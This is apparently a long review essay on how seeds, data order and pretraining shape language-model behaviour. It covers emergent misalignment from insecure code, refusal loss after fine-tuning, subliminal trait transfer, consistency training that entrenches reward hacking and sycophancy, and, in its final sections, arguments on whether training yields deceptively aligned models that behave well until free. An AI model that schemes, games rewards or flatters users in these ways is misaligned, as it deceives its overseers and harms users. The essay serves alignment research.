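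The pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same pretrained base and 1.33 between models with different bases. When the models were grouped by instruction data, the averages were closer, at 1.24 within groups and 1.28 between them. The original versions of OLMo and T5 lean in opposite directions on two of the biases, and most of the retrained models leaned the same way as their base on those two. Publicly available versions of two other pretrained models, Llama 2 and Mistral, also grouped mainly by base.

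The seed had a moderate effect. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a test of factual knowledge did, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The original models had a fuller kind of fine-tuning, which may explain some of the mismatch, rather than chance.

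Both this experiment and the refusal study find that fine-tuned models inherit much of their behaviour from pretraining. But Itzhak and colleagues had only one pretraining run of each base model, and OLMo and T5 also differ in corpus, design and size. Any of these differences, or the particular run, could explain the inherited biases. Only repeated pretraining, as in DataDecide, can separate the effect of the corpus from that of the run.

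### Harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how consistent this effect is. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters and a Mistral model with seven billion on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets, with all safety-related questions removed. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each resulting model fulfilled.

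Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned for four passes through the data fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that difference comes from sampling the answers, but with 440 requests and rates near these, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points.

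Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and harmfulness rose far less. Most of the damage therefore came from the unfamiliar content of the human-written answers, not the mechanics of fine-tuning. A developer can predict from the training recipe that safety will get worse, but would need several runs to say by how much. With only one run per setting, the seed could have reversed the researchers' conclusion about whether sampling more randomly makes the Llama models more harmful.

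### Misalignment that spreads from a narrow lesson

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The measured rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

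In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on twelve openly available models, with two seeds each. They trained one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences, three times each. A second model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Subtracting the insecure copy's average score from the secure copy's removes the effect of fine-tuning on code in general.

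| Model | Loss of alignment, first seed | Loss of alignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no significant effect. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the twelve are consistently susceptible and that three are susceptible with one seed but not the other. This overstates how much the seed mattered. A loss of 1.02 was significant for Qwen3-235B while a loss of 1.34 was not for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, so a modest change in the size of the effect can move a model across the significance threshold. There is no sign in these results that some runs learned general malice and others did not, but two runs per model are too few to reveal clusters.

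All five models in the table lost more alignment with the second seed. If the seeds had no common effect across models, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that the same seed would be worse for all five. The second seed may have put the training examples in the same, more harmful order for different models, but the result could also be chance.

The training data had a clearer influence than the seed. Insecure code produced significant misalignment in 28% of the combinations of model and seed, but reckless medical advice produced it in all twelve models. Some of the increase was to be expected because the test sentences, like the medical advice, concern harm and safety. Larger models were more susceptible to both kinds of data, and the effect of code was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion weights. If this pattern holds, experiments on small models will understate the problem.

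A model usually learned most of the coding task before its behaviour elsewhere got worse, but the point at which it got worse varied with the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last saved version without significant misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who stopped both runs at step 20 would have found significant misalignment in only one model.

A single score can also hide differences in what kind of misalignment a model has. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles across the eight kinds. Similar average refusal rates can also hide different refusal profiles. Nobody has yet measured how much of a model's misalignment profile depends on the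 training recipe and how much on the particular run.

All of these experiments started from a finished pretrained model and varied only the later training. They may therefore miss the larger source of variation, as an experiment on refusal would have done if it had used a single base model. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) suggests that the starting model can matter a great deal. It repeated cases in which a trait such as hopelessness had grown stronger over several cycles of fine-tuning. With the same starting model and new seeds for the later cycles, the trait grew again in 25.3% of the repetitions. When the starting model was also retrained, the trait grew in only 0.6%. The original recipe therefore predicted the trait's growth poorly, and having the particular starting model improved the forecast considerably.

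### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn than the narrow one

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could in principle learn only to write insecure code, or it could learn to be harmful in general. Both solutions fit the fine-tuning data equally well, because the data contain only code. As with the two grammar rules, the outcome therefore depends on which solution training reaches more easily.

Both solutions have to change the model's behaviour on code, but the narrow one also seems to have to keep that change from spreading. In the formula from singular learning theory, c log n − dn, d is zero because the two solutions fit the data equally well. If the narrow solution is more complex by just c = 1, then with 6,000 examples the odds favour the general solution by 6,000 to 1. More examples of the same kind would only increase the odds. The narrow solution would better fit examples of good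 behaviour on other topics, so adding them would make d positive and could reverse the odds. The value of c here is an assumption, but the calculation shows how a small difference in complexity could make nearly every run generalize in the same way.

Experiments support such a preference. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions and found the general one much easier to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite this result and look for a way to reach the narrow solution instead. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice and varied how the step size rose and fell during training, hoping to push some runs into a different loss basin. A run that had found the narrow solution would fit the financial data at least as well as another run while remaining better aligned elsewhere.

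Zhang and colleagues found no convincing example. The apparent differences in alignment between such runs shrank as they tested the models on more questions, and how misaligned a model became depended mainly on how well it had fitted the financial data. They note that the runs may have ended in the same basin, or in different basins that all lead to broad misalignment. Either would make it easier for a developer to predict the outcome from the recipe. However, the test covered only one model and one dataset, and varying the step-size schedule is only one way to look for another solution.

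Nadaf suggests why training can easily reach the general solution. He described a speaker to a 14-billion-parameter model as either reckless or careful, had it read the same answers in both cases, and recorded how its internal signals differed. The differences lay in a similar small set of directions for code and for three unrelated subjects. The model therefore already represented a reckless character in much the same way across subjects before anyone fine-tuned it to misbehave. Fine-tuning on bad advice in one subject could then strengthen that character in every subject.

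To test this, Nadaf removed these directions from the model's signals throughout fine-tuning. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so the experiment did not produce the narrow solution. The experiment was done by one researcher on one model, and it does not show whether another pretraining run would develop the same directions.

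The strength of the general solution is also hard to predict, despite the preference for it. In Nadaf's own runs on code, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the security-course version, which should have been safer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Even if several seeds agree, a developer might therefore be unable to predict the effect of a slightly different dataset.

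## Does the order of training leave a lasting mark?

A new random seed changes a training run by chance, but a developer can also change it deliberately by reordering the data or starting from a different model.

A system shows hysteresis if its state depends on past external conditions as well as present ones. The usual example is an Earth covered in ice. Ice reflects more sunlight than land or open water, so a frozen planet absorbs less heat and tends to stay frozen. An ice-free planet under the same Sun tends to stay ice-free.

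A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. The Earth receives an average of 340 watts of sunlight per square metre. Suppose that it reflects 30% of this without ice and 60% with it, and that the atmosphere keeps the surface 33°C warmer in both cases. If the planet radiates as much heat as it absorbs, its average temperature is about 14°C without ice and −19°C with it. Sunlight would have to weaken by about 21% to bring the ice-free planet's average down to freezing point. Once ice covered the planet, restoring the old sunlight would not melt it, because melting would require sunlight about 39% stronger than today's.

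Early data may still affect a finished model only because later training was too short to remove the effect. That effect is temporary rather than hysteresis, just as a pot of water stays warm after someone turns off the stove but eventually cools to room temperature. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to continue the later training and see whether the effect fades.

### The last data before post-training

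In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with a billion weights and trained each copy on a different final portion of pretraining text. The original model had already been trained on 49 billion tokens, and each copy was trained on another 500 million, about 1% as many. One copy got ordinary web text. Another got safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. Each of the other four got mathematics, synthetic educational text, text about how AI should behave, or web text filtered differently.

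All six copies then had the same post-training, which began with 100,000 example answers, some of them refusals. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The preference data rewarded helpfulness, so any loss of refusals was a side effect.

Before DPO, the copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 points in the copy trained last on web text and by 24.0 points in the copy trained last on safety text. The other four copies had little or no consistent protection against this loss. The web and safety copies also differed when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both learned to solve about 59% of the problems, but refusal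 fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy.

The copies therefore behaved alike before the last stage but responded differently to it. Similarly, the air may be equally warm over a warm sea and a cold one on a given day, but the following weeks will differ. A forecaster making a prediction of the first kind about a half-trained model can't rely on its current behaviour alone, because the weights hold differences that a behavioural test may miss.

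To isolate the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. With the safety text last, refusal fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on three sets of harmful requests. With the safety text first, it fell by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, about as much as in copies trained without safety text. Another 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove most of the safety text's benefit.

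This looks more like the warm pot than the frozen planet. The protection also shrank when the copies branched off later in pretraining, from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it may be noise. The share of training seems to matter more than the amount of text, because 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect at the earliest branching point, while 5 million had almost none.

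The three seeds in the main experiment varied only post-training, so chance during the extra pretraining could have contributed. Repeating the experiment with a Pythia model gave a difference in the same direction, though its copies did not start with equal refusal rates. The benefit was also limited, because mainly a general tendency to refuse survived. The safety copy refused more harmless requests too, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

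### Pretraining on stories about AI

Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes models behave the same way. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well. They then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

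| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

These results are for the models before post-training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 34% of the scenarios covered by the documents. The model trained on documents about good behaviour did so in 9%, so it kept its advantage. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour started with a higher rate than the ordinary model but finished with a lower one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with more examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

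Each recipe had only one run because pretraining was so expensive. The refusal study gives a rough idea of what chance might do. Chang and colleagues report that a single model's average non-refusal rate typically lay 3.4 points from its recipe's average, so two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by 3.4 × √2, or about 5 points. If misalignment varies as much, chance could easily explain the increase from 45 to 51%, but probably not a difference of 25 points.

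The good behaviour survived the later training, but this is weak evidence for hysteresis because that training hardly opposed it. The safety examples in post-training were mostly about users asking for dangerous or toxic material, while the scenarios were about deception and seeking power.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good documents only at the end, in an extra 1% of pretraining. After post-training, the model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had appeared throughout. Late data therefore did nearly as much with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, which agrees with the order test by Lu and colleagues. By contrast, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that timing effects might resemble critical periods in vision, when an animal has to see normally to develop normal sight. That comparison would lead us to expect early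 data to matter most.

### When post-training sets a model's opinions

Post-training also has an order, and Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through it in *Value Drifts*. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had another model judge whether each answer was in favour, opposed or neutral.

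The first stage, training on example answers, had a large and rapid effect. In one set of examples, taken from real chatbot conversations, 72% of the relevant answers took no side. Training a small Llama model on this set raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps. In a second, synthetic set, 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Training the same model on that set barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 15 points.

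The next stage used standard preference data and changed these early opinions very little. The preferred and rejected answers in such data usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style, so this stage did little to train the models out of those opinions.

Bhatia and colleagues built a preference set in which one answer in each pair supported a position and the other opposed it. With this set, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already tended to support it. When they reversed the preferences, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition.

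The starting point matters because the DPO objective depends on how much training changes the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one, relative to the starting model. If training multiplies those odds by ten, a position that starts with a probability of 50% rises to 91%, but one that starts at 5% rises to only 34%. The same preference data can therefore produce different opinions in two models that start with different ones. Another method, PPO, explicitly penalizes moving away from the starting model, and it changed support for immigration by no more than two points in either direction.

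### Does reversing the data reverse the disposition?

A direct test of hysteresis is to apply a forcing, then its opposite, and see whether the system returns to its original state. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned the models on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which caused emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers to the same questions or on secure code.

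| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Original models | After harmful training | After corrective training | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated misalignment | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.19 | about 30% |
| Harmfulness, trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 56% |
| Harmfulness, code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 53% |

The self-ratings measure how a model describes itself when asked in several ways whether it is, for example, good or evil, or honest or dishonest. For harmfulness, another model judged the answers to 320 provocative prompts, and only the worst of ten answers to each prompt counted. By this measure, more than half of the increase in harmfulness remained, so the models' descriptions of themselves recovered further than their behaviour did.

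The effect of corrective training varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The largest trivia model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.18, while the smallest code model's rose from 0.21 to 0.23. A developer therefore can't assume that an equal amount of opposite data will undo earlier training.

The remaining harm is less clearly hysteresis. Vaugrante and colleagues gave the models a fixed amount of corrective training, and more might have removed the rest. Fine-tuning itself may also have caused some of the harm, since Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even harmless question-and-answer data makes models more harmful. To rule this out, researchers would have to train an original model only on the correct answers and compare it with the realigned one.

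### Subliminal learning

In the experiments above, the developer could see what the data might teach, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case where this was not possible. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing any output that contained more than numbers, they trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often. They called this subliminal learning, and found it when teacher and student began as the same model but not when they began from independent random weights.

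A gradient step that changes one trait can also change another because the two depend on shared weights. Suppose a teacher model has just two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its liking for cats is c = w₁ + 2w₂, and its tendency to write a certain number is n = w₁ + w₂. The gradient of c is (1, 2), so a step of size 0.1 to increase the teacher's liking for cats changes its weights by (0.1, 0.2). This also raises n by 0.3, although nobody trained the teacher on numbers.

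A student with the original weights learns to imitate the teacher's numbers. Its n is 0.3 below the teacher's, and the gradient of n is (1, 1), so a step of size 0.1 changes its weights by 0.1 × 0.3 × (1, 1) = (0.03, 0.03). Its liking for cats therefore rises by 0.03 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.09.

We can write this in a general form. Let g_c and g_n be the two gradients, and let ε and η be the teacher's and student's step sizes. The teacher's n changes by ε(g_c · g_n), and imitating that change alters the student's c by

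ηε(g_c · g_n)².

A square cannot be negative, so the student's liking for cats either rises or stays the same. If a student starts with the same n but uses its weights differently, so that its liking for cats is c = w₁ − 2w₂, the same step lowers that liking by 0.03. The formula then contains the product of two different numbers, one from each model, which can have either sign. The argument is exact for this simple model, but in a real network it holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights change.

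In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of their starting state a teacher and student must share for transfer to occur. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million weights and counted transfer as clear when a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
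|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A common starting state therefore makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary for it. In a second family of models, sharing a pretrained model again gave the most transfer, but sharing only the initial weights gave no advantage. The gradient argument also cannot explain all of the transfer. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number occurred as often as before, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia. Part of the transfer therefore came from the frequencies of the numbers, which models with different weights could also learn from.

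How much a student learns also depends on how far its pretraining has gone. In another version of the experiment, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. Teachers from step 2,000 of pretraining passed their preference on to students from much later steps. Later teachers had a stronger preference but passed almost none of it on to students from step 2,000, because those students did not yet have what they needed to learn it.

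Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights, vanished when they trained the whole model, and usually disappeared when the instructions in the test differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues, however, got transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Subliminal learning is good evidence that the effect of data can depend on the state of the model, but it may be too fragile to cause many surprises in practice.

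### When a model learns from its own answers

Because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, small early differences can grow. Take a model that chooses between actions A and B, which always earn equal rewards. Each action has a score, and the model chooses A with probability

p = e^{s_A} / (e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}).

Suppose the training program adds 0.1 to an action's score each time the model tries it and earns the reward. If p starts at 60%, the model tries A more often, so A's score rises faster and the model tries A even more often. If the actions occur exactly as often as their probabilities imply, p reaches about 96% after 50 tries. If p starts at 40%, it falls to about 4%. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the early difference of 20 percentage points has grown to about 92.

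Gradient methods correct for part of this by giving rare actions a larger push. When the model tries A, the difference between the scores, s_A − s_B, rises by ηr_A(1 − p), where η is the step size and r_A the reward. When it tries B, the difference falls by ηr_Bp. Since A occurs with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, the average change is

ηp(1 − p)(r_A − r_B).

With equal rewards this is zero, so only chance can favour one action. If A earns more, the model moves towards A, but very slowly when p is close to zero. For example, if A earns 1, B earns nothing and η = 0.1, then after 500 average steps a model that started at p = 50% chooses A 98% of the time, while one that started at 1% chooses it only 2% of the time. The difference is temporary, because the second model would reach 90% after about 1,200 steps. But a developer who stops at step 500 will get two models with opposite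 dispositions.

Consistency training also teaches a model from its own answers. It trains the model to respond similarly to related prompts or across repeated attempts, usually without a human judging which response is right. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani applied seven such methods to open models that they had first trained to misbehave in particular ways.

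The results depended on the model's existing behavior. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task) in about 80% of runs, and two reduced emergent misalignment in about three quarters. Sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer, usually became worse, and fell in only 12 to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

Africa and Mani argue that consistency training weakens behaviour that changes easily with the wording of a prompt and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. Some of the methods train the model on the highest-scoring of several generated answers, which makes misalignment more common if high-scoring answers are more often misaligned. However, much of the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment also occurred when models trained on their own answers without any selection, so selection cannot be the main cause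 of those reductions. Selection did contribute to the increase in sycophancy. A developer who knows only the training method therefore cannot predict even whether it will strengthen or weaken a behaviour, because that depends on the model's existing dispositions.

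## What does the answer change in arguments about dangerous AI goals?

Arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous usually include a claim about which goals training produces. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) examined one such claim. A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal, which it can pursue later if training leaves that goal intact. During training it behaves just like a model that has the intended goal, so the two have the same training loss. Which one training produces therefore depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, as it does with two grammar rules that fit the same questions.

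Researchers understand this bias poorly, so Hubinger argued the case twice, once assuming low path dependence and once assuming high. Both times, he assumed that training will eventually be so demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three types of model could then perform perfectly. An internally aligned model has the developers' objective as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal, and does what the developers want for the time being.

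### If the simplest solution wins

With low path dependence, every run reaches much the same solution, so we only need to know which type of model the bias favours. Hubinger divides a model into its knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding good plans, and a goal. All three types of model need about the same knowledge and procedure, so they differ mainly in how complex the goal is. The internally aligned model's goal has to specify the developers' whole objective, and the corrigibly aligned model's goal has to specify exactly whose wishes to follow. The deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and this goal stays as simple when the developers' objective becomes more complicated.

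Suppose each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the probability that training produces it. If the simplest aligned goal needs ten more bits than the simplest deceptive one, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of deception. Hubinger called this being ten bits "underwater". He did not know whether the real number was nearer ten or 10,000, but thought developers could perhaps overcome a ten-bit gap.

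A bias towards fast computation would favour the aligned models, because a deceptive model also has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal. Hubinger expected this bias to help little. In one set of translation models, the smallest models that fitted the training data exactly did worst on new text, so developers have good reason to build larger models and give them more computation.

A commenter on the talk objected to the comparison of goals, arguing that a deceptive model must represent the developers' objective somewhere, or it could not pursue that objective as a means to its own ends. An aligned model could use the same representation as its goal, with almost no added complexity. Hubinger had told a questioner that a deceptive model can infer the objective each time it runs, so its weights don't have to store it. But a corrigibly aligned model also infers what the developers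 want. The two sides therefore disagree about how many bits it takes to specify whose wishes to follow, and nobody has measured that.

### If the order of learning matters

Hubinger asks which changes gradient descent will make first if path dependence is high. Early in training, a model picks up proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one video game experiment, the coin an agent was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to go right.

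Training then improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world together, because improving either one brings diminishing returns. For the model to become internally aligned, its proxies would have to become perfect before it understood that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for any complicated objective. More probably, the model will learn what the developers want while its proxies are still crude, and it would score better if it acted on that knowledge.

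Gradient descent can do this in two ways. The first is to replace the proxies with a pointer to the objective the model already represents, which makes the model corrigibly aligned. But the pointer has to pick out exactly the right thing. A duckling that follows the first creature it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if that creature is a human. Correcting such errors takes many more training steps.

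The other way is to extend a proxy into the future, so that the goal changes from collecting coins in the current game to collecting them indefinitely. A model that understands training can then infer that it will get the most coins by satisfying the developers until it is free to stop. Hubinger argues that this change is small and immediately gives the best score the model's knowledge allows. The score then no longer depends on which long-term goal the model has, so gradient descent exerts almost no pressure to change it.

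The change may not be small. One commenter pointed out that a model must be able to plan far ahead before a long-term goal can affect what it does. An aligned model could score well without this ability, so training might produce an aligned model sooner.

Another commenter questioned whether these assumptions produce path dependence at all. The argument seems to assume that each step reduces the loss on all the training data as quickly as possible, and that training never moves a model between solutions with equal loss. If so, changing the order of the data would not change the sequence of steps or the resulting model, although using different data could.

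Real gradient steps use small batches, and Kwok and colleagues found that far smaller disturbances can change the final network. But the commenter was right about the structure of Hubinger's argument. Hubinger describes the path he considers easiest and expects training to follow it. If he is right, nearly every run will end in deception, so the recipe is transitive for deception in Lorenz's sense. The order in which a model learns things would then help explain why it becomes deceptive, but would not make the outcome differ between runs.

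When a reader asked for numbers, Hubinger gave about a 90% chance that deceptive alignment will eventually appear if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and about 70% for language modelling alone. He asked readers not to take these figures too seriously. They are degrees of belief, not frequencies across training runs, and the difference affects whether to retrain after a first model proves deceptive. Someone who was 90% sure that the recipe always produces deceptive models would then have little reason to train another. But if the recipe produces deceptive models in 90% of runs, a few more runs may well produce one that isn't deceptive.

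### Counting possible goals

Hubinger introduced his simplicity argument by counting possible models. There is essentially one way to have exactly the developers' goal, he argued, but a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, so there are many more possible deceptive models. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly criticise the version in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, his term for much the same behaviour.

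Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument, about addition, that reaches a false conclusion. There are 100 million pairs of whole numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. If a network is trained on the correct sums for 992 pairs, nearly all the assignments that fit those sums are wrong for almost every other pair. Counting assignments would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new pairs, but in the experiment Belrose and Pope cite, networks learned to add them.

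Networks can also fail in this way. When other researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on new images, the resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on other images. Ordinary training passes close to such networks but doesn't produce them. Belrose and Pope conclude that training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data. They also deny that a model has a separate "slot" that could hold any goal, and regard goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

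The mistake they identify is treating all possibilities as equally likely without knowing what produces them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw a straight line at random across a circle, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle? The question has no answer until we specify how to draw the line. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

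Defenders of the counting argument reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, or settings of the weights, instead of input-output tables. Suppose programs are 100 bits long, a general rule for addition takes 20 bits, and a memorized table takes 90. The remaining bits can have any value, so 2⁸⁰ programs contain the rule and only 2¹⁰ contain the table. Programs that generalize are then 2⁷⁰ times as common as programs that memorize, which agrees with networks' tendency to generalize. Mingard and colleagues similarly argued that training finds a function about as often as random weights compute it.

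This answer defends counting as a method, but it doesn't show that more settings of a real network's weights lead to deception than to honest pursuit of the intended goal. Hubinger has said he would be happy to count settings of the weights, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively.

Carlsmith defends a looser version, in which the wide variety of goals that could lead to scheming is a reason to take scheming seriously until we know more. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It is sensible to guess that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. Learning that he plays golf, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, hardly changes this guess. Carlsmith argues that, in the same way, the fact that networks avoid memorizing does not show that they avoid scheming.

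The video game agent gives some evidence about which goals training tends to produce. According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training games was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Training produced the intended rule, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the altered games. Another commenter replied that scheming is different, because a model with any long-term goal could give the right answer in every training game, wherever the coin was. Adding examples can rule out a crude proxy such as "go right" without ruling out a goal that leads to correct behaviour on every example.

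### Can the endpoint be foreseen without the path?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, summarizes their thesis as saying that if developers train future AIs with methods resembling today's, the AIs will have preferences very different from human ones and, once they are more powerful than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict this outcome without knowing how events will unfold, just as a chess player can predict that the program Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

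The training part of this claim is a prediction of the second kind, since it goes from the training method to the outcome without predicting the steps between. The claim could be true even if different runs produced different goals, but only if every possible set of goals were fatal. In the convection equations at r = 20, we can predict z without knowing which way the fluid will roll, but only because we can solve for both directions and see that z is the same. Nobody can solve for all the possible outcomes of AI training, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

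Repeated runs could provide some evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a hundred turns out differently, a researcher would need 299 runs without an exception. Even then, the result would apply to only one recipe, while the thesis covers every recipe that resembles today's. In the experiments described earlier, outcomes varied with the recipe, and some recipes produced the intended rule in nearly every run. But those models were too weak to understand and exploit their own training, so the results neither confirm nor refute a claim about models that can.

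*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. This criticism seems fair for the final catastrophe, which nobody could observe and then report. It is less fair for the claim about preferences, because researchers can check whether models pursue unintended goals more consistently as they become more capable.

In a forum exchange about forecasts like this one, a sceptic rejected the comparison with weather and climate. He argued that a climate forecast predicts averages, whereas these forecasts are more like claiming that the climate of 2100 is easier to predict than that of 2040. Another participant replied that the later climate sometimes is easier to predict. If a major Atlantic current were going to collapse before 2095, most likely around 2050, we could be more than 95% sure that it would be gone in 2100, but only about 60%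 sure that it would still be flowing in 2040. Similarly, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say exactly when.

The sceptic accepted that such cases exist, but pointed out that in chemistry, for example, we have strong theory and evidence that a reaction will settle into a particular equilibrium. He had seen no comparable argument for AI, and even a known equilibrium need not be one in which everyone dies. The Stockfish example also assumes a two-sided contest in which the AI wants to win and its victory is fatal to humans.

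We can predict the atom's endpoint because its decay is irreversible and leads to a known product. Potassium-40 atoms also decay eventually, but about nine in ten become calcium and the rest become argon. So the fact that a process must end doesn't imply that it can end in only one way. Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to believe that no run of any such recipe ends with acceptable goals, and the number of possible bad goals does not provide one.

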